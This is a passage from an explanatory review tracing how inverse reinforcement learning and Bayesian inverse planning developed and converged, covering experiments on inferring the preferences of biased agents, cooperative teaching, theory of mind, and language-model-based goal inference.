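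The second experiment was more demanding because people had to write their own explanations. There were no earlier trips, and the walker might be misinformed. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path, and 40 explained a version of Beth's in which the noodle shop was closed. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and matched each to a property in the model. For example, "falsely believes the noodle shop is open" meant that the walker assigned a probability above 0.85 to the shop being open. They then computed how probable each property made the observed path.

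People and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring properties for both paths. With only four properties, this means they agreed on which one came last, which a random ranking would do one time in four for each path. The more interesting result is that false beliefs and ordinary preferences scored higher than temptation. Evans and colleagues explain that even a naive or sophisticated agent takes these paths only if its utilities fall in a narrow range. In the example above, if every value of the café from 0 to 40 is equally likely, the probability of Alice's path is only 14 per cent and that of Beth's is 9 per cent. Bayes' rule penalises the temptation explanation for this, as it penalised unnecessary subgoals in the earlier maze experiments.

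In the third experiment, fifty people saw the same agent make three trips and judged its preferences directly. Two trips ended at a doughnut shop, and on the other the agent took Beth's long route to the café. The frequency of the visits suggests that the agent prefers doughnuts. A model without time inconsistency gives the same result, because it can only account for the detour as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and 54 per cent of participants chose the café.

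The similarity of 59 and 54 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The first is the model's confidence and the second is a share of people, so they should match only if people divide in proportion to the probabilities. The 54 per cent also represents only 27 of 50 people, and an evenly divided population would produce a majority at least that large about one time in three. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points for a 95 per cent confidence interval, but the usual formula gives about 14, so their figure may be a standard error. The experiment still supports a weaker conclusion, that many people do not equate what somebody chooses most often with what they value most.

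### Procrastinators and hikers

The workshop paper extends the method to other human limitations. In one problem from Evans and colleagues, a person can promise a friend prompt comments on a paper. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1, once, and brings a benefit R on every later day until the paper is submitted. Each day spent with the promise unfulfilled lowers utility by a tiny amount. The observer sees the person make the promise on the first of eight days and never do the work.

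If R is 0.6, k is 1, and we ignore the tiny daily cost, promising now and working tomorrow is worth about 0.23 to a naive agent on the first day, so they promise. On the second day, working at once is worth −0.04, because the cost is now immediate, while working tomorrow is worth 0.16, so they put it off. They delay on every following day for the same reason. An agent who did not discount would gain 2.6 by promising and working straight away.

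An observer who assumes the agent is unbiased in this way must conclude that R is below about 0.17, that the agent is very erratic, or both. Evans and colleagues report that the inferred R is higher when the model allows for discounting than when it assumes optimality, because impatience can explain some of the delay, but that it is still low. In the textbook's version, the observer watches somebody wait until the last of ten days to do a task and revises the estimates of their reward, noise and impatience each day.

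In another problem, a hiker named John chooses a spectacular tall peak over a short one despite a small risk of disaster. A rational hiker would weigh the disaster by its exact probability. The workshop paper also considers a hiker who imagines a few possible outcomes and averages them. If the risk is 1 per cent and he imagines ten outcomes, there is a 90 per cent chance that none is a disaster. An observer who assumes exact reasoning then concludes that John values the view enough to accept a danger he never considered, and the worse the disaster, the larger the error. Kumar reports that methods which assume an optimal agent can make arbitrarily bad mistakes in such scenarios.

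The remaining cases involve short-sighted agents. One kind ignores all rewards after a certain time, and the other ignores the value of information it would gain after a certain time. Such agents may return to a familiar restaurant and never try the one next door. An observer who assumes perfect foresight will tend to overestimate how much the agents like the familiar one.

### What each literature supplied

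Evans and colleagues treat the two names as labels for one approach, inverting a model of rational choice. They write that this "is known as" inverse reinforcement learning "in an RL setting", citing Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, and as Bayesian inverse planning "in the setting of probabilistic generative models", citing the 2009 article by Baker and colleagues. In their AAAI slides, they add the economists' term, structural estimation.

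The model's parts have different origins, although the authors do not always say which.

| Part of the model | Closest earlier work |
|---|---|
| Numerical utilities with a uniform prior | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning |
| An agent that expects its own later mistakes | Inverse planning |
| Checking every hypothesis | Inverse planning |
| Inferring beliefs and utilities together | The MIT group's *Bayesian Theory of Mind* |
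| Hyperbolic discounting, naive and sophisticated agents | Psychology and economics |
| Human judgments as the test | Inverse planning |

Machine learning also contributed the application, a system that could act on what it learned.

The AAAI paper's 20 references lean towards cognitive science. Five are by Joshua Tenenbaum and his collaborators, and three are on inverse reinforcement learning. Those three are Ng and Russell's paper, which first defined the problem, and two from 2014 that assume random errors, one of them about a robust form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Although the AAAI paper joined the two fields, it did not cite the best-known methods published between Ng and Russell's paper and the 2014 work, by Ramachandran and Amir, Abbeel and Ng, and Ziebart and colleagues.

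### Limits of the approach

The planning problems were small. The AAAI examples take place on a grid with a handful of restaurants, and exact inference is possible only because there are so few places and unknowns. Ten candidate values for each of six unknown quantities give a million possible agents, and the program has to solve the planning problem for each one. Every additional bias multiplies that number. False beliefs also make each problem harder, because the agent has to plan for everything it might observe on the way. According to the textbook, the time needed to do this exactly grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem.

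The observer can also recognise only the biases included in the model. In the restaurant examples, it infers utilities only for the restaurants, so it would probably mistake a person who enjoys long walks for someone avoiding temptation, like Beth. Adding more possibilities to the model makes that mistake less likely but leaves more explanations for every path, the same trade-off as in the row of five cells.

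The model also assumes that the agent's real preferences are its utilities before discounting. It therefore treats what Alice wants at the start of her walk as her real preference, rather than what she wants at the door of the doughnut shop. That is reasonable for a smoker who regrets smoking, but less obviously right for someone who makes strict resolutions and is glad to break them. Both would take the same path, so the path alone cannot show whether the assumption is right.

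Evans and colleagues said further work should prioritize more realistic settings and a standard other than human judgment. The second matters because people who watch Alice may share a mistaken theory of why she ate the doughnut, and a model that agreed with them would also be wrong. The grant proposal that Kumar reproduces included a plan for a more direct check by running the algorithms on real-world data and comparing the results with people's judgments about their own preferences. Neither 2015 paper did this.

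## Work that used both literatures from 2016 onward

At NIPS 2016, two groups presented nearly the same idea, that someone teaching a task should not simply perform it as well as possible. One group were computer scientists at Berkeley, and the other were mostly psychologists. Both started from inverse reinforcement learning, but only the psychologists' paper cited inverse planning.

### Two papers on teaching

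Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley wanted robots to pursue what people want. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they described two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

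"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) replaced passive observation with a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Both can get more reward if the robot learns the function, so the human has a reason to teach it.

In their example, the human first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90, which are worth 45.9. If the human made one of each instead, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. The human would lose 0.02 on the first two items and gain 4.1 on the robot's.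 In the best solution for both players, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a human guiding a robot around a grid, with 500 random reward functions. The robot used Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method. It inferred the rewards more accurately, and lost less reward when acting on them, when the simulated human took an instructive route past several good places than when the human went straight to the best one. The robot did best when it assumed the human was moderately reliable, because if it assumed a perfect human, too many reward functions would produce the same route.

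The paper extends Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that a learner should act on the average reward function. Its 26 references include work on the economics of employers and employees, but none on inverse planning. This is probably not because the field was unknown to its authors, since one of them, Anca Dragan, had drawn on the psychology of action understanding in 2013. The closest the paper gets to that psychology is a citation of her work with Srinivasa on robot movements that communicate an intention.

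The other paper was *Showing versus Doing*, by Mark Ho, two computer scientists at Brown University and two other psychologists. They combined Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a psychological theory of teaching by example. According to that theory, a good teacher picks examples that rule out the alternatives. To teach the concept "even number", 2, 18 and 202 work better than 2, 2 and 2, which would suggest the number two. In their model, an observer infers the reward function R by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, as if the person were only doing the task. A teacher picks a path with a probability that depends on what the observer would conclude from it:

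P(path | R) ∝ P(R | path)^α

Suppose one path would leave the observer 60 per cent sure of the right reward function and another would leave them 90 per cent sure. The teacher takes the more informative path 60 per cent of the time when α is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when α is 5.

Ho and colleagues tested this on people. In their first experiment, 59 participants moved to one of three goals on a grid, either to collect a bonus or to show a partner where the reward was. For two of the goals, each of which came up three times, the researchers counted how often participants approached from the more informative side. Participants who were showing a partner did so 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for those collecting a bonus.

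In the second experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Somebody who walks efficiently to the goal reveals little about the colours they never step on. The 58 participants seemed to understand this. Those who were teaching visited a wider variety of safe colours and returned an average of 1.38 times to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the others. They earned as many points as the others did.

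The researchers then gave the recorded paths to an existing inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that everyone was only doing the task. The algorithm still recovered the true rewards better from the people who were teaching. The Berkeley group had predicted that experienced users of such systems would adapt their demonstrations in this way, and these participants did so without that experience.

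This paper combines the two literatures more completely than the others from these years. It cites the 2009 inverse planning article, Ramachandran and Amir, Abbeel and Ng, and the Berkeley paper. It also uses both fields' tests, comparing the model with human behaviour and measuring the distance between inferred and true rewards.

### What the student thought was behind the building

The MIT group's next major paper, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), addressed the false beliefs that the group's 2009 models could not represent. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican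 truck, even though it does not appear in the scene.

The model treats the student's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the current state and acts on probabilities for the rest. The student gets a different utility from each truck and loses a small amount of utility with every step. He updates his beliefs based on what he can see. The observer assumes that he follows the softmax choice rule and infers his beliefs and utilities together.

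Beliefs and preferences have to be inferred together because a confident belief and a strong preference can lead to the same action. Suppose he is beside the Korean truck, which is worth 5 to him, and the Mexican truck may be at the far spot. Walking there reduces the value of the outcome by 2, as does walking back, and he will return if the Mexican truck is not there. If Mexican food is worth 9 to him, the walk is worthwhile only if he thinks the truck is there with a probability of at least two thirds. If it is worth 13, a probability of 40 per cent is enough.

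In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 such scenes and rated how much the agent liked each truck and what it had expected to find. In the second, 176 people saw only the agent's path and judged which of six arrangements of three food carts was the real one. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Arrangement of carts |
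|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from the agent's motion | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion-cue model did as well as the full model on beliefs, but only after Baker and colleagues fitted ten weights to people's ratings. The second experiment separates the two models better, since the cue model did much worse there even with 48 fitted weights. The full model also captured less detail about desires than its correlation of 0.91 suggests. The scenes fell into seven types, and once the researchers controlled for type, the model's desire ratings for individual scenes no longer correlated with people's.

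The second row of the table bears on inverse reinforcement learning. In its classical form, as Arora and Doshi describe it, the agent sees the whole state and the transition probabilities are known. An observer who makes those assumptions can explain the student's detour only as a mistake. The 2017 experiments therefore in effect test classical inverse reinforcement learning as a theory of how people infer mental states, and it fails to account for their inferences about beliefs.

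The paper does not present the result that way. None of its 55 references is a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, not even the Ng and Russell paper that the group had cited in 2006 and 2009. The group did cite five works on finding approximate solutions to partially observable problems, so it was still following research on planning. It also cited two papers co-written by Prashant Doshi about agents that reason about one another.

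### One problem or two

Arora and Doshi's 2018 survey of inverse reinforcement learning cites the MIT group's work in turn, in a single sentence on potential applications. They recall that Russell had hoped for models of human and animal behaviour, and cite the group's work on goals and on helping as examples. Most of the other applications they list are in engineering. In one, a computer learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to fly a remote-controlled helicopter through advanced manoeuvres. They suggest judging accuracy by comparing the learned reward with the true one or, better, by comparing the behaviour that each produces. Neither comparison uses an observer's judgments.

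The clearest argument for merging the two literatures came from psychology, in Julian Jara-Ettinger's 2019 paper "Theory of Mind as Inverse Reinforcement Learning". Jara-Ettinger had helped to design the food-cart experiment. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. If his proposal is right, algorithms written to train robots are also candidate theories of how people understand one another. Rawat and Rust credit him with explicitly connecting inverse planning to inverse reinforcement learning, though they still describe cognitive science as a parallel stream of work.

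Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) took up the proposal from the computing side. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, they reviewed the main inverse reinforcement learning algorithms and asked which mental state each part could represent.

| In inverse reinforcement learning | In theory of mind |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Desires |
| Transition probabilities the agent expects, and what it can observe | Beliefs |
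| Rationality parameter | How rational the observer takes the agent to be |
| Methods for imperfect agents or several reward functions | Intentions |

The first row is easy because the algorithms are designed to infer rewards. The other rows require extensions, since the basic problem assumes that the observer knows the agent's view of the world and that the agent pursues one objective well.

Four years after Jara-Ettinger's paper, Ruiz-Serra and Harré concluded that researchers still needed to understand better how the psychological concepts relate to existing algorithms before inverse reinforcement learning could serve as a basis for theory of mind.

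Some researchers in inverse reinforcement learning also assume that the people being observed use theory of mind. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) infer each team member's reward function from the team's behaviour. Earlier methods assumed that team members already knew one another's goals, whereas Wu and colleagues assume that each member works out the others' goals from their actions and adapts. In Ullman and colleagues' 2009 model of helping, one agent also had to model how another plans, but the model was meant to explain the judgments of people watching.

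### Language models as planners

Since 2025, researchers who infer goals from behaviour have often used a language model for part of the calculation, and they mostly call the method inverse planning. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) defines Bayesian inverse planning as inverting a partially observable decision process, and cites the 2017 food-truck paper for it. Its method tracks what the agent believes at each step, but a language model supplies the probability of each action given a goal and a belief. The method then picks the hypothesis that makes the whole record most probable.

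*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the same approach to robots. A person and a robot build something together while looking at it from different sides, and the robot does not know the person's target. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do, given how the construction looks from their side. The model then compares these predictions with what the person has done and assigns each target a probability. The robot uses these probabilities to plan its actions and decide what to say.

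Psychologists use language models for a different part of the problem. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, kept an explicit model of choice and asked a language model to supply the options. In the older experiments, the researchers had to specify every action and its cost, which is possible in a maze but not in a story about two people at a food truck. Here one language model component proposes what the pair could have done instead, and another scores each action for how well it satisfies their desires, how much effort it takes and how risky it is between people. The risk matters less in close relationships:

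discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy grows. (This γ is not a discount factor.) The cost of an action is its physical effort plus this discomfort.

Suppose two people want a burrito worth 3 to them. They can share bites at a risk of 2, fetch a knife at an effort of 1, or leave. Let γ and β be 1, and suppose the pair is equally likely to be close (I = 0.9) or formal (I = 0.1). Under the softmax rule, a close pair shares bites 66 per cent of the time and a formal pair 28 per cent, so an observer who sees them share is 70 per cent sure that they are close. If the knife is farther away and takes an effort of 4 to fetch, the observer is only 57 per cent sure, because even a formal pair would then probably share.

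Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments in which 1,554 people read everyday stories and inferred what a pair wanted, how they were related, or what the physical situation was. The researchers fitted their model to all but one story and tested it on the one left out. They compared it with a standard inverse planning model without discomfort and with a model that included only discomfort. The full model captured people's inferences about desires, relationships and situations. The experiments were mostly about food and covered one dimension of relationships, so they do not show that the method works for relationships in general.

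### How far the merger went

The two literatures were always closest in their mathematics, but recent work has partly moved away from the mathematics they shared. Chen and colleagues still calculate a utility for every option. When a language model supplies the action probabilities directly, researchers don't need to compute Q-values, and Bayes' rule is the main thing left in common with Ramachandran and Amir. This makes it possible to study situations that nobody could write down as a Markov decision process. However, the language model's predictions of what people would do contain no explicit account of costs that a researcher could inspect or adjust when the surroundings change.

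Inverse reinforcement learning has meanwhile moved towards larger reward functions. Rawat and Rust describe a model of travellers' route preferences that Google researchers fitted to 110 million trips on Google Maps. It has 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Others apply the method to language models, as in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which cites Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper and recent work on imitating text. A posterior over a short list of goals would be of little use for either purpose.

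Citation across the two literatures has improved, though unevenly. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) cites the 2017 food-truck paper, Jara-Ettinger's proposal and the maximum entropy paper. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) cites work on deep inverse reinforcement learning, Bayesian goal inference and inverse planning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) instead traces inverse planning to Verma and Rao's work on imitation and to the MIT group, which is a fair history of goal inference that doesn't start from Russell or Ng. Chen and colleagues likewise introduce inverse planning as a standard cognitive model of theory of mind, without mentioning inverse reinforcement learning.

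The two fields have merged least in how they test their models. Psychologists still compare their models with human judgments, and engineers still check whether the learned reward produces good behaviour. Ho and colleagues could do both because they had told their participants which tiles were safe, so they knew the true reward function and could watch people act on it. Researchers don't know the true reward function of a driver choosing a route or a couple sharing a burrito.
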